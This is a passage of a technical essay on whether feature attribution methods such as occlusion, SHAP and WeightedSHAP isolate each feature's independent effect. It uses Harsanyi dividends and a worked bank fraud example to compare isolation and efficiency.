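# Whether feature attribution methods isolate each feature's independent effect on a prediction

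## What a feature attribution is and what an independent effect is

A feature attribution explains a single output of a predictive model by giving each of the model's inputs a signed score. The inputs, called features, might be facts about a loan applicant, pixels of an image, or words of a sentence. The output, called the prediction, is treated here as one number, such as a risk score or a classifier's score for one class. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that users want to know which features mattered and by how much. Dozens of methods produce such scores. Occlusion hides one feature and records the change in output. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. WeightedSHAP is a variant of SHAP with adjustable weights.

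Features in a model often act together, and then it is unclear what any one of them contributes alone. A feature's score may therefore not be the effect of that feature by itself, even though *TaylorPODA* (Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, 2025) describes the aim of a family of feature attribution methods as measuring each feature's independent contribution.

Suppose a bank screens card payments with a model that has two features. The first, x1, equals 1 if the payment comes from a device the customer has never used before, and 0 otherwise. The second, x2, equals 1 if the amount is unusually large, and 0 otherwise. The model computes

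f = 2x1 + x2 + 3x1x2

in points of risk. A large payment from a new device therefore gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 points, and an analyst has to look at it. Real fraud models have many more features and no formula short enough to read, but the situation is common enough. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, had professional fraud analysts review cases on a screen that showed the model's score next to a bar chart of attributions. For the bank's payment the chart would have two bars. Two of the 6 points clearly go with the new device and one with the large amount. The other three appear only when both features equal 1, and it is not obvious whose bar they belong in, if anyone's.

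Such a score explains the model's output for one payment, whereas a global importance measure describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. It also describes the model rather than the world, so a large score for "new device" helps explain why the model flagged the payment but doesn't show whether new devices lead to fraud. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers seldom state.

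### Why removing a feature means replacing it

The natural way to measure a feature's part in a prediction is to remove the feature and see how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this principle in 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and occlusion. But the bank's model needs a number for both of its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, that most models cannot handle arbitrary gaps in their input. Some early methods trained a separate model for every subset of the features. But ten features require 1,024 models, and this approach compares different models when the question was about one of them. Most methods keep the original model and replace the removed feature's value with a stand-in.

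The value function, v(S), is the model's output when only the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest have stand-in values. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the prediction. If S is empty, v(S) is the starting point against which a method measures everything else. Three kinds of stand-in are common.

A fixed baseline is a single reference input b, often all zeros or the average of the data, whose values replace whatever is absent:

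v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere).

For the bank, a sensible baseline is an ordinary payment from a familiar device, (0,0). Setting x2 to 0 then gives v({1}), the output when only the new device counts as present, as 2 points.

The marginal value function, which many papers call interventional, replaces the single reference with an average over background data. The absent features take their values from one past payment after another, whatever the present features happen to be:

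v(S) = average of f(x on S, X elsewhere), with X drawn from the background data.

If one past payment in five was large, v({1}) is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 points. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), this is the most common way to calculate v.

With the conditional value function the average runs only over cases that agree with the input on the features in S:

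v(S) = average of f(X), given that X matches x on S.

Suppose that half of all payments from new devices are large. Then v({1}) is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 points, because knowing that the device is new changes how likely the payment is to be large.

The same model and the same payment have produced 2, 2.8 and 4, and each number is a correct answer to a slightly different question. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that a fixed baseline needs one run of the model for each set S, while the two averages need many. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list a weakness of each method: a fixed baseline is very sensitive to the choice of reference, the marginal average breaks the links between absent and present features, and the conditional average is hard to estimate when there are many features.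 Breaking those links can mean running the model on cases that never occur, such as an applicant aged 20 with 30 years in the same job.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and treated the other two as approximations to it. If the features are statistically independent, the conditional average equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, the marginal average equals the output at a fixed baseline where each feature is set to its mean. Real data and models rarely meet both conditions, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) found in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the choice changes the scores a great deal. The bank's example uses the fixed baseline (0,0) from here on because it makes the arithmetic easiest to follow.

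### Marginal contributions and Harsanyi dividends

With the value function settled, the effect of adding a feature is a subtraction. The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S that lacks it is

v(S with i) − v(S).

The new device has two such numbers. Adding it alone raises the output from 0 to 2, a contribution of 2. Adding it when the large amount is already present raises the output from 1 to 6, a contribution of 5. The large amount likewise contributes 1 alone or 4 when the device is already present. In a model without interactions, the two numbers for each feature would be equal, and there would be no dispute about what to attribute to it. Here they differ by 3, which is the effect of the interaction between the two features.

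The independent effect of a feature is its marginal contribution to the empty set, v({i}) − v(empty set). Fumagalli and colleagues call this the pure effect. For the bank's payment, the pure effect is 2 for the new device and 1 for the large amount. An interaction effect is a part of the output change that arises only when all the features in a set of two or more are present.

To measure interaction effects in general, researchers use a quantity from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups create and share value. The Harsanyi dividend of a set, H(S), after the game theorist John Harsanyi, is what the set produces over and above everything its smaller subsets already account for. As a formula it is an alternating sum over all subsets T of S:

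H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where |S| is the number of features in S. The set itself enters with a plus sign, the subsets with one feature fewer with a minus, those with two fewer with a plus again, and so on down to the empty set. The alternation corrects for double counting. For a single feature the sum reduces to v({i}) − v(empty set), so the independent effect is just the dividend of a set of one. For a pair it is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(empty set), which for the bank is 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3.

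| Features present | Output v | Dividend H |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| new device (x1) | 2 | 2 |
| large amount (x2) | 1 | 1 |
| both | 6 | 3 |

These dividends match the coefficients in the model's formula only because the baseline is zero. With another baseline, some of the product term would count toward the single-feature effects.

An example with three features shows the cancellation. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) imagine a network that recognises a study room from three objects, each either present (1) or absent (0), with the rule 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book. The output is 5 with all three objects, 3 with book and desk, 3 with book and lamp, and 0 with desk and lamp. It is 3 with the book alone, and 0 with the desk alone, the lamp alone or no objects. The dividend of all three is therefore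 5 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 2. The dividend of book and desk is 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 0, as it should be, because the two together produce the same output as the book alone.

Dividends can also be negative. If an alarm outputs 1 when either of two sensors fires, each sensor has an independent effect of 1. Both together also produce 1, so the dividend of the pair is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The sensors are redundant, so adding their independent effects counts the same output twice, and the negative dividend subtracts the excess.

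The dividends of all the subsets of a set T, including the empty one, add up to v(T), and Fumagalli and colleagues note that no other measure has this property. In the bank's case, 0 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. Any marginal contribution is therefore also a sum of dividends. Adding feature i to a set S adds the dividend of i alone and the dividends of every group made up of i and one or more members of S. When the amount is large, the new device contributes 5, which is its own dividend of 2 plus the pair's dividend of 3. Dividends are useful for comparing attribution methods because a method that averages marginal contributions mixes dividends in proportions that one can calculate.

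A model with d features has 2^d dividends, which is over a million for 20 features and too many for an analyst to read. Attribution methods reduce them to d scores, one per feature, so they must either assign the interactions to individual features or leave them out.

The compression matters because a feature's independent effect and its interactions can have opposite signs. In a 2024 experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the model scored it at about 0.81, against a baseline of about 0.54. The independent effect of "but" was negative. However, adding it to all the other words raised the score, and its average contribution over all sets of words was also positive. The word shifts the sentence from criticism to praise, and it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".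 This example shows that a correct independent effect can have the opposite sign to a word's role in the full sentence, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

Mathematicians call this alternating sum the Möbius transform. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) applies it to counterfactual explanations, which compare an input with an altered version of it. The original input serves as the baseline, and the dividends break down the change in output between the two.

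### The same effects in a Taylor expansion

Some attribution research uses calculus to define independent and interaction effects. A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function around a chosen point as a sum of terms. Each term multiplies a constant, a derivative at that point, and powers of the distances from it. Deng and colleagues expand the model at the baseline b and group the terms by which features they contain, regardless of the powers. A term such as (x1 − b1)² involves only one feature, and they call it a Taylor independent effect. A term such as (x1 − b1)²(x2 − b2) involves two, and they call it a Taylor interaction effect of that pair.

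Deng and colleagues prove that, for a differentiable model and a fixed baseline, the dividend H(S) equals the sum of all the Taylor terms that involve exactly the features in S. Setting a feature to its baseline value makes its distance from the baseline zero, so every Taylor term containing that feature is zero. This leaves v(S) equal to the output at the baseline plus the terms whose features all lie in S. If the Taylor terms are grouped by the features they involve, the groups for all subsets of S add up to v(S), as the dividends do. Only one set of numbers can do this for every S, so the groups equal the dividends.

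The expansion is easy to check on the bank's model if one treats the model's formula as a function of continuous inputs. At (0,0), the derivative with respect to x1 is 2, the derivative with respect to x2 is 1, and the mixed second derivative is 3. All other derivatives are zero. The mixed term appears twice in the expansion, once for each order of differentiation, each time with a factor of one half. At the input (1,1), each feature is a distance of 1 from its value at (0,0), so the terms are again 2, 1 and 3.

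The equality holds only if the model has derivatives and its Taylor series adds up to the model's output, which Fumagalli and colleagues state as an explicit premise. Many neural networks use ReLU, which has no derivative at zero, so Deng and colleagues reason about a smoothed replacement instead. A decision tree's output jumps from one constant value to another, so its derivatives are useless here. Dividends require neither condition, since one can compute them from the values v(S) for any model.

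The fixed baseline also matters. Tang and colleagues describe their method using Taylor terms around a single point, but they define the output for a partial set of features as an average over background data. Each dividend is then the average of many Taylor effects, one for each background point used as a baseline, and this average may not equal the effect computed at any single point. The dividend is the safer definition, and the Taylor terms help readers picture it when the conditions hold.

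### The Shapley axioms and two meanings of isolation

Compressing the dividends into one score per feature requires a rule, and the best-known rule comes from a paper of 1953 by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on dividing the value of a cooperative game among its players. Shapley set out conditions, or axioms, that a fair division should meet. With features in place of players they are:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline output.
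- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every set containing neither of them get equal scores.
- Null player: a feature whose marginal contribution to every set is zero gets a score of zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

Exactly one rule meets all four axioms, and SHAP applies it to predictions. The axioms constrain how the scores are computed from v, but not the choice of v. None of them is defined in terms of an independent effect. The null player axiom comes nearest, since it gives no credit to a feature that contributes nothing, but by itself it doesn't limit the score of any other feature. For the bank's payment, efficiency requires the two scores to sum to 6. Symmetry and null player don't apply directly, because the two features contribute different, nonzero amounts.

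Other researchers start from the effects themselves. Deng and colleagues propose that a feature's independent effect should go entirely to that feature, and that an interaction effect should go entirely to the features that take part in it. Tang and colleagues turn the same ideas into postulates called precision, federation and zero-discrepancy, the last of which is another name for efficiency.

Together, precision and federation mean that a feature's score includes its whole independent effect and excludes every effect that doesn't involve the feature. We can call this property weak isolation. The score can still include interactions that involve the feature, and weak isolation doesn't determine how large the feature's share of them is. For the new device, any score from 2 to 5 satisfies weak isolation, because it consists of the device's own 2 points plus anywhere from none to all of the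 3 points that the device and the large amount contribute jointly.

Strict isolation is the narrower requirement that a score contain only the feature's independent effect. The new device must then get 2 and the large amount 1. An ordinary reader would expect this of an isolated effect, but the scores sum to 3 while the prediction is 6 points above the baseline. Strict isolation is incompatible with efficiency unless the interaction effects cancel out.

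The study room example makes it harder to decide which kind of isolation, if either, an attribution score should meet. Under strict isolation the desk scores 0, even though removing it from the full picture lowers the output from 5 to 3, so an analyst would be wrong to read the zero as "the desk made no difference." Under weak isolation the desk can get a share of the 2 points it adds together with the lamp and the book. But the book's score may then combine its own 3 points with a share of the same 2, and the total wouldn't show how much the book adds alone.

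## What occlusion, SHAP and WeightedSHAP include in a feature's score

Occlusion, SHAP and WeightedSHAP all score a feature using its marginal contributions. A marginal contribution is the change in the model's prediction when the feature is added to a set of other features. In a model with d features, each feature has 2^(d−1) marginal contributions, one for each set it could join. Occlusion uses one of them, while SHAP and WeightedSHAP average over many. Each marginal contribution equals the feature's own dividend plus the dividends of the groups it forms with features already in the set, so it excludes every effect that doesn't involve the feature.

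Rules that skip the subtraction don't have this property. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) apply one such rule to a three-player game, valuing each player at the average worth of all the groups that include that player. One player always adds exactly 1 to any group, yet the rule gives that player 4.25, and this value rises when another player becomes more productive.

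The same thing happens with the bank's payment. The average output over the sets that include the new device is (2 + 6)/2 = 4 points. This is within the range of 2 to 5 that weak isolation allows, but half a point of it is the large amount's own effect. If the bank raised the coefficient of x2 from 1 to 4, the device's score would rise by 1.5 points, even though nothing about devices had changed. The device's marginal contributions would not change.

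### Occlusion

Occlusion hides feature i alone. With N for the set of all features,

occlusion score of i = v(N) − v(N without i).

This is the marginal contribution of i to the largest set it can join. All the other features are present, so every group that includes i appears in the score, and at its full size:

occlusion score of i = H({i}) + Σ H(S), over all sets S of two or more features that include i.

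Deng and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for Taylor effects. For the bank, the new device scores 6 − 1 = 5 points, which is its own effect of 2 plus the joint effect of 3. The large amount scores 6 − 2 = 4, which is its own effect of 1 plus the joint effect of 3. The two scores sum to 9, more than the model's output of 6, because both include the joint effect. In the study room example, the book scores 5 and the desk and the lamp score 2 each, which also sum to 9, while the output is 5.

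Redundant features have the opposite problem. In the alarm with two sensors, hiding one sensor changes nothing because the other still sets off the alarm, so both sensors score 0. Each score is the sum of the sensor's full independent effect of 1 and the interaction of −1, so it satisfies weak isolation. Weak isolation limits which effects go into a score, but an analyst who sees only the two zeros can't tell what those effects are.

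The result also depends on hiding one feature at a time. According to Gevaert and Saeys, Zeiler and Fergus proposed occlusion for images in 2014. A grey square slides across the picture, hiding many pixels at once, and each pixel's score is the average change in output over the positions that cover it. Deng and colleagues analyse a version that cuts the image into fixed patches. They show that a pixel's score then includes the independent effects of all its neighbours in the patch, as well as interactions among those neighbours that don't involve the pixel itself. If the bank hid both features together, each would score 6, and the device's score would include the point that comes from the amount alone.

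Patch occlusion therefore fails weak isolation for individual pixels, though it satisfies the criterion if each patch counts as a single feature. Deng and colleagues find that LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, two methods that pass scores backward through the layers of a neural network, can also credit an input with part of an interaction among other inputs.

### SHAP

SHAP averages the marginal contributions of a feature over all the sets it could join. The formula that Lundberg and Lee took over from Shapley is

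SHAP score of i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], over all sets S without i.

The factorials count orderings of the features. Suppose the features switch from their stand-in values to their actual values one at a time, in random order. The fraction in the formula is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the SHAP score is the average change in output when i switches.

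The dividends follow from the same picture. When i switches, the output changes by the dividends of all the groups that i completes, which are the groups whose other members have already switched. Feature i completes a group only if it comes last among the group's members. In a random order every member is equally likely to come last, so for a group S this happens with probability 1/|S|. A feature always completes the group that consists of itself alone. Hence

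SHAP score of i = H({i}) + Σ H(S)/|S|, over all sets S of two or more features that include i.

With two features there are two orderings. The new device contributes 2 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 3.5. The large amount contributes 1 or 4, for an average of 2.5. The scores sum to 6, as efficiency requires, because the shares of each interaction add up to the full interaction. In the study room example, the book scores 3⅔ and the desk and the lamp score ⅔ each, for a total of 5. In the alarm example, each sensor scores ½.

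Gevaert and Saeys's proof that Shapley's rule is unique shows where the equal split comes from. They start with a game whose value is 1 if all members of a group R are present, and 0 otherwise. Players outside R contribute nothing, so they get 0. The members of R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts sum to 1, so each member gets 1/|R|. Every value function that assigns 0 to the empty set is a weighted sum of such games, with the dividends as weights, so additivity extends the equal split to all of them.

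Weak isolation and efficiency do not by themselves require equal shares. Integrated Gradients, a method for differentiable models, averages the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Deng and colleagues show that it divides each Taylor term among the term's features in proportion to their powers. For the model x1²x2 with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), SHAP gives each feature ½, while Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ to x1 and ⅓ to x2. Both divisions are efficient and assign the effect only to x1 and x2.

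SHAP does not strictly isolate each feature's effect because its scores include shares of interactions. A model without any interaction, f = 3.5x1 + 2.5x2, would produce the same two bars as the bank's chart for this large payment, so a reader can't tell the two models apart from those SHAP scores. But the model without interaction would give a new device with an ordinary amount 3.5 points, while the bank's actual model gives it 2.

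Deng and colleagues also checked their decompositions numerically in 2023, on small models trained to recognise handwritten digits. For polynomial models, the scores they derived for occlusion and SHAP matched the computed scores exactly. For a three-layer neural network, the average errors were 2.46% for occlusion and 1.18% for SHAP. But they kept only Taylor terms up to the second order, and their baseline was the input plus random noise. The terms they left out have little effect that close to the input. The proofs establish the decompositions, but the low errors don't show that interactions of three or more features are small when the baseline is far from the input, such as a black image.

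### WeightedSHAP

SHAP's average gives the same total weight to every set size. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, let those weights vary, because they expect some set sizes to be more informative than others. They first average the marginal contributions of feature i over all sets of j − 1 other features and call the result Δ_j. The index j thus counts the features present once i has joined, and runs from 1 to d. The score is then

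WeightedSHAP score of i = w_1Δ_1 + w_2Δ_2 + … + w_dΔ_d,

with weights that are never negative and sum to one. If every weight is 1/d, the score is the SHAP score. With all the weight on j = d, it is the occlusion score. With all the weight on j = 1, it is the first marginal contribution, which is the independent effect itself.

Some counting shows what other weights do. Take an interaction among t features, one of which is i. It is part of i's marginal contribution to a set only if that set contains the other t − 1 members. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. There are C(d−1, j−1) sets of j − 1 other features. The required members take up t − 1 places in such a set and leave j − t places for the d − t features outside the group, so C(d−t, j−t) of the sets qualify. Each set size therefore contributes that fraction of the interaction, times its weight. An interaction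 of t features enters the score with the coefficient

c_t = Σ w_j × C(d−t, j−t) / C(d−1, j−1), for j from t to d.

In terms of dividends, the score is the sum of c_|S| × H(S) over all sets S that include i. The table gives the coefficients for a model with four features.

| Weights | c_1 (independent effect) | c_2 (pairs) | c_3 (triples) | c_4 (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all on j = 1 (first marginal contribution) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
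| all on j = 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| all on j = 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| all on j = 4 (occlusion) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 on each (SHAP) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The SHAP row is the average of the four rows above it, and its entries are the shares 1/t from the argument about orderings. Other weights give a different weighted average of the same four rows.

The column for c_1 contains only ones because the two binomial numbers are equal when t = 1, so c_1 is the sum of the weights, which is one. Every choice of weights therefore includes the independent effect in full. Kwon and Zou's definition requires this through a strong form of the null player axiom, which says that a feature that adds the same amount to every set must get exactly that amount. Game theorists use the term "semivalue" for a rule that satisfies this condition along with symmetry and additivity.

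For pairs, the fraction in the formula reduces to (j − 1)/(d − 1), the share of the other features already present when i joins, and c_2 is the weighted average of that share. It is zero only if all the weight lies on j = 1, so WeightedSHAP meets strict isolation only in that case. The coefficients never rise as groups get larger, because a set that contains all the required members of a large group also contains those of any smaller group within it. The coefficient for an interaction of all d features is w_d.

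With two features, c_2 is w_2. The bank's scores are 2 + 3w_2 for the new device and 1 + 3w_2 for the large amount, which sum to 3 + 6w_2. The sum equals 6 only if w_2 is ½, the weight SHAP uses.

The same holds for any number of features. Each interaction of t features appears in t scores, so the scores contain t × c_t of it in total. Efficiency for every model requires this product to be 1, and only equal weights for all set sizes achieve that. Gevaert and Saeys state the general result that the Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency. Another well-known semivalue, the Banzhaf value from the study of voting power, gives equal weight to every set rather than to every set size. Each score then includes 1/2^(t−1) of any interaction between its feature and t−1 others. In the study room example, the book gets 3.5 and the desk and the lamp get 0.5 each, which leaves half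 a point of the output unassigned.

Kwon and Zou compute the scores under each of a list of candidate weights and keep the candidate that does best on a measure the user chooses, usually AUP in their experiments. One candidate puts all the weight on j = 1, and another puts it all on j = d. The others come from a family with two parameters, α and β, for which the formula above gives c_2 = β/(α + β). They range from α = 16 and β = 1, where a pair enters with 1/17, to α = 1 and β = 32, where it enters with 32/33. With the fixed baseline, the new device's score could therefore be 2, 5 or any of several values between about 2.18 and 4.91. A reader would need to see the chosen weights beside the chart to know how much of the interactions a WeightedSHAP score contains.

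WeightedSHAP also compares the candidate weights separately for each input. The score for a new device may then include a tenth of its interactions with other features on one payment and nine tenths on the next. A change in another feature's independent effect can also influence the device's score indirectly, by leading the search to different weights, which change how much of the device's interactions the score includes. Weak isolation still holds, because the score contains only effects that involve the device. But an analyst who compares scores across payments would be comparing different mixtures of independent effects and interactions.

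### Removal and aggregation are separate choices

All these formulas take the value function v as given. They describe how a method aggregates outputs into a score, whatever rule it used to remove features. Two frameworks from 2024 are organised around this separation between removing features and aggregating outputs.

Fumagalli and colleagues classify attribution methods by which of the three kinds of stand-in replaces an absent feature and by how far interactions count toward a score. A pure effect excludes interactions, a partial effect includes an equal share of each, and a full effect includes them in full. For a single feature, these are the first marginal contribution, SHAP and occlusion, respectively. Their guide for practitioners covers the stand-in and the treatment of interactions in separate questions, after the questions of whether the user wants to explain one prediction or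 the whole model, and whether the user cares about single features, groups or interactions.

Gevaert and Saeys express the same separation as a formula. A feature's score is a weighted sum of model outputs with different features removed, and theformula lets users choose the weights independently of the removal rule. For feature i, occlusion assigns a weight of +1 to the output with all features present and −1 to the output with only i removed. The first marginal contribution assigns +1 to the output with only i present and −1 to the output with all features removed.

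They add a third choice, the quantity to explain. It could be the prediction, or the model's error on one case or over a whole dataset. Permutation importance, a common global measure, applies occlusion's subtraction, with marginal removal, to the error over a dataset. A feature may therefore change individual predictions a lot and still score low if the model would be about as accurate without it.

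The bank's example shows how the two choices combine. Suppose that one payment in five is large, one in ten comes from a new device, and half of the payments from new devices are large. The new device then gets these scores:

| Rule for removing features | First marginal contribution | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed baseline (0,0) | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| marginal average | 2.25 | 3.38 | 4.5 |
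| conditional average | 3.45 | 3.6 | 3.75 |

From left to right in each row, the score includes none, half and then all of the interaction between device and amount. The effects also change size from top to bottom. The interaction is 3 points with the fixed baseline, 2.25 with the marginal average and 0.3 with the conditional average. How a method divides the interaction hardly matters in the last row, because most of the joint effect is already counted in the single-feature terms. A new device makes a large amount more likely, so the device's first marginal contribution in that row includes some of the amount's influence. It is disputed whether that is still an independent effect.

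This complicates comparisons between the published methods. Gevaert and Saeys list occlusion with a single baseline and WeightedSHAP with the conditional average. SHAP appears in their lists under several names, one for each way of removing features. On the bank's payment, the original occlusion would give the device a score of 5, while the original WeightedSHAP would give it a score between 3.45 and 3.75. Most of that gap comes from the removal rule and would remain even if WeightedSHAP put all its weight on j = d, where its aggregation rule is the same as occlusion's.

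The aggregation rule can matter just as much when the removal rule stays the same. In a 2024 experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues trained a model on California house prices and measured how much each feature affects the variation in its predictions, using marginal removal throughout. Median income had almost no effect by itself, but its full effect was large because it interacts strongly with latitude and longitude. A chart of first marginal contributions alone would have made income look nearly irrelevant. This measure is global and doesn't explain a single prediction, but the arithmetic is the same.

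The aggregation rule also affects computing time. With a fixed baseline, computing all the occlusion scores for a model with 20 features takes 21 runs of the model, one with every feature present and one with each feature missing in turn. The first marginal contributions also take 21 runs. Exact SHAP scores need the model's output for every set of features, which takes more than a million runs, so in practice SHAP usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model. WeightedSHAP needs the same marginal contributions as SHAP.

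### Isolation and efficiency compared

With a fixed baseline, a dividend depends only on how the model's output changes when the features in its set move away from their baseline values, so the coefficients determine which properties each method has. Occlusion, SHAP and WeightedSHAP all meet weak isolation when they hide or add one feature at a time. If a model has no interactions, the three methods give the same scores and meet every property in the table below, so a "no" in the table means that the method lacks that property for some models.

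WeightedSHAP therefore satisfies Tang and colleagues' precision and federation postulates for any weights when the baseline is fixed. A finding that it violates them would have to rest on different assumptions, such as a different value function or a stricter reading of the postulates.

| Method | Share of an interaction of t features | Bank's scores (device, amount) | Weak isolation | Strict isolation | Efficiency |
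|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First marginal contribution | 0 | 2, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| SHAP | 1/t | 3.5, 2.5 | yes | no | yes |
| WeightedSHAP | c_t | 2 + 3w_2, 1 + 3w_2 | yes | only if w_1 = 1 | only if all weights are equal |
| Occlusion | 1 | 5, 4 | yes | no | no |

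## The case for dividing the whole prediction into fair shares

Of the methods compared above, only SHAP produces scores that always add up to the whole change in the prediction. For the bank's payment, that is 3.5 + 2.5 = 6 points. SHAP's defenders think shares of interactions belong in a score, because the score is one feature's share of an outcome that the features produced together, and their joint effects are part of that outcome.

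The idea comes from dividing bills. If three shops rent a van together for 600 euros and a bookkeeper assigns only 300 euros to individual shops because the rest arose from joint use, the bill has not been fully divided. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the model to the cost function, the features to the players, and the scores to the cost shares. They treat efficiency as part of framing the problem, since the task is to apportion the entire difference between the prediction and the baseline output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) explained single predictions this way in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, seven years before SHAP. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) still describes attribution as distributing the total predictive value among the players.

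Suppose the bank sends every payment with 5 or more points to an analyst. Bars of 3.5 and 2.5 add up to 6, which explains why the analyst received this payment, whereas bars of 2 and 1 add up to only 3, which is below the threshold.

### Why a full division cannot isolate each feature

The dividends of all sets of features add up to the prediction, so with N for the set of all features

v(N) − v(empty set) = Σ H({i}) + Σ H(S),

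where the first sum runs over single features and the second over all sets of two or more. Strict isolation makes each score equal to H({i}), so the scores add up to the first sum. Efficiency makes them add up to the left-hand side. A method can therefore satisfy both only if the second sum, the total of all interaction effects, is zero. For the bank's payment it is 3. Those 3 points belong to neither feature alone, and no cleverer formula can put them into the scores while keeping them out.

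Interaction effects can add up to zero. With all three features present, the model x1 + x2 + x3 + 2x1x2 − 2x2x3 outputs 3, and each feature's independent effect is 1. Scores of 1, 1 and 1 are then both strictly isolated and efficient, although a chart of them shows neither interaction. This works only because the two interactions cancel for this input. If x3 is 0, the output is 4, but the independent effects add up to only 2.

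With a fixed baseline, both requirements can hold on every input only if the model has no interactions. An input that differs from the baseline in two features has only one possible interaction, so that interaction must be zero. Once all pairwise interactions are zero, the same argument applies to three-way interactions on inputs that differ in three features, and so on for larger groups.

SHAP's defenders accept this and give up strict isolation. WeightedSHAP gives up efficiency instead, in the hope of better rankings.

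### Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem

Wanting a full division doesn't settle how to divide. Any split of the bank's 3 joint points adds up. Lundberg and Lee argued for one particular split with a theorem about methods that explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. They asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the prediction. This is efficiency.
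- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every set rises or stays the same, that feature's score does not fall.

Once the value function is fixed, they said, only the Shapley formula has all three.

The core of this comes from the economist Peyton Young, who proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with the consistency property. Young's version doesn't need to assume additivity or the null player axiom. The null player axiom follows from the other properties. If a feature never changes the output, its marginal contributions are all zero, just as they would be in a model with constant output. Symmetry and efficiency give every feature zero in the constant model, so consistency gives this feature zero in the original model too. This is an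 advantage for explaining models, because consistency is much easier to justify than additivity.

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) makes the case with two small decision trees that use fever and cough. The first tree has a high output only if the patient has both. The second gives the same output plus an extra amount if the patient has a cough. Cough matters more in the second tree, yet the importance measures in popular software gave it less credit there.

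A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first tree outputs 8 for patients with both symptoms and 0 otherwise, the second outputs the same plus 1 for a cough, and a quarter of the patients end up in each of the four leaves. The software followed a patient down the tree and credited each feature with the change in the average output at its split. If the first tree splits on fever first, the average for a patient with both symptoms goes from 2 to 4 to 8, and cough is credited with 4. If the second tree splits on cough first, the average goes from 2.5 to 5 to 9, and cough is credited with only 2.5. SHAP averages the credit over both orders, so cough's score rises from 3 in the first tree to 3.5 in the second.

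However, the theorem as Lundberg and Lee printed it is false. They left out symmetry because they believed that consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample that removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. The drops add up to the full change. The rule is also consistent, because each score is a single marginal contribution and so cannot fall when all of that feature's marginal contributions rise. But if two features produce 1 each alone and 3 together, the rule gives them 2 and 1, which violates symmetry because the features are interchangeable. Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that restores symmetry and applies both symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present.

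The bank's payment shows how much the conclusion depends on each premise. The table includes two rules not yet discussed. One divides the total equally among all features that make any difference, and the other divides it in proportion to the independent effects.

| Rule | Device | Amount | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First marginal contribution | 2 | 1 | local accuracy |
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | local accuracy |
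| Remove the device, then the amount | 5 | 1 | symmetry |
| Equal division | 3 | 3 | consistency |
| Division in proportion to independent effects | 4 | 2 | consistency |
| SHAP | 3.5 | 2.5 | none |

Missingness excludes none of the rules here, because both features are present in this payment. Lundberg and Lee needed it mainly to adapt Young's proof to their setting. Consistency alone does not exclude occlusion or the first marginal contribution, but it does exclude the two rules whose scores depend on other features' independent effects. For example, if the coefficient of x2 rose from 1 to 2, the proportional rule would cut the device's score from 4 to 3.5, although nothing about the device had changed.

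The theorem also leaves the choice of value function open, as Sarpong and Commey point out. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the course of diabetes from ten features, and the model ignored seven of them. SHAP with the conditional average still gave those seven nonzero scores. This doesn't break the null player axiom, which applies to the value function v. Knowing an unused feature can change the conditional average, and therefore v, because it carries information about the features the model does use.

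### Whether equal splitting is fair

In Gevaert and Saeys's proof, the features in an interaction get equal shares of its effect because they are interchangeable in a game that contains only that interaction. Additivity means they get the same shares of that effect in the full model. In the bank example, the device and the amount each get 1.5 of the 3 points they add jointly.

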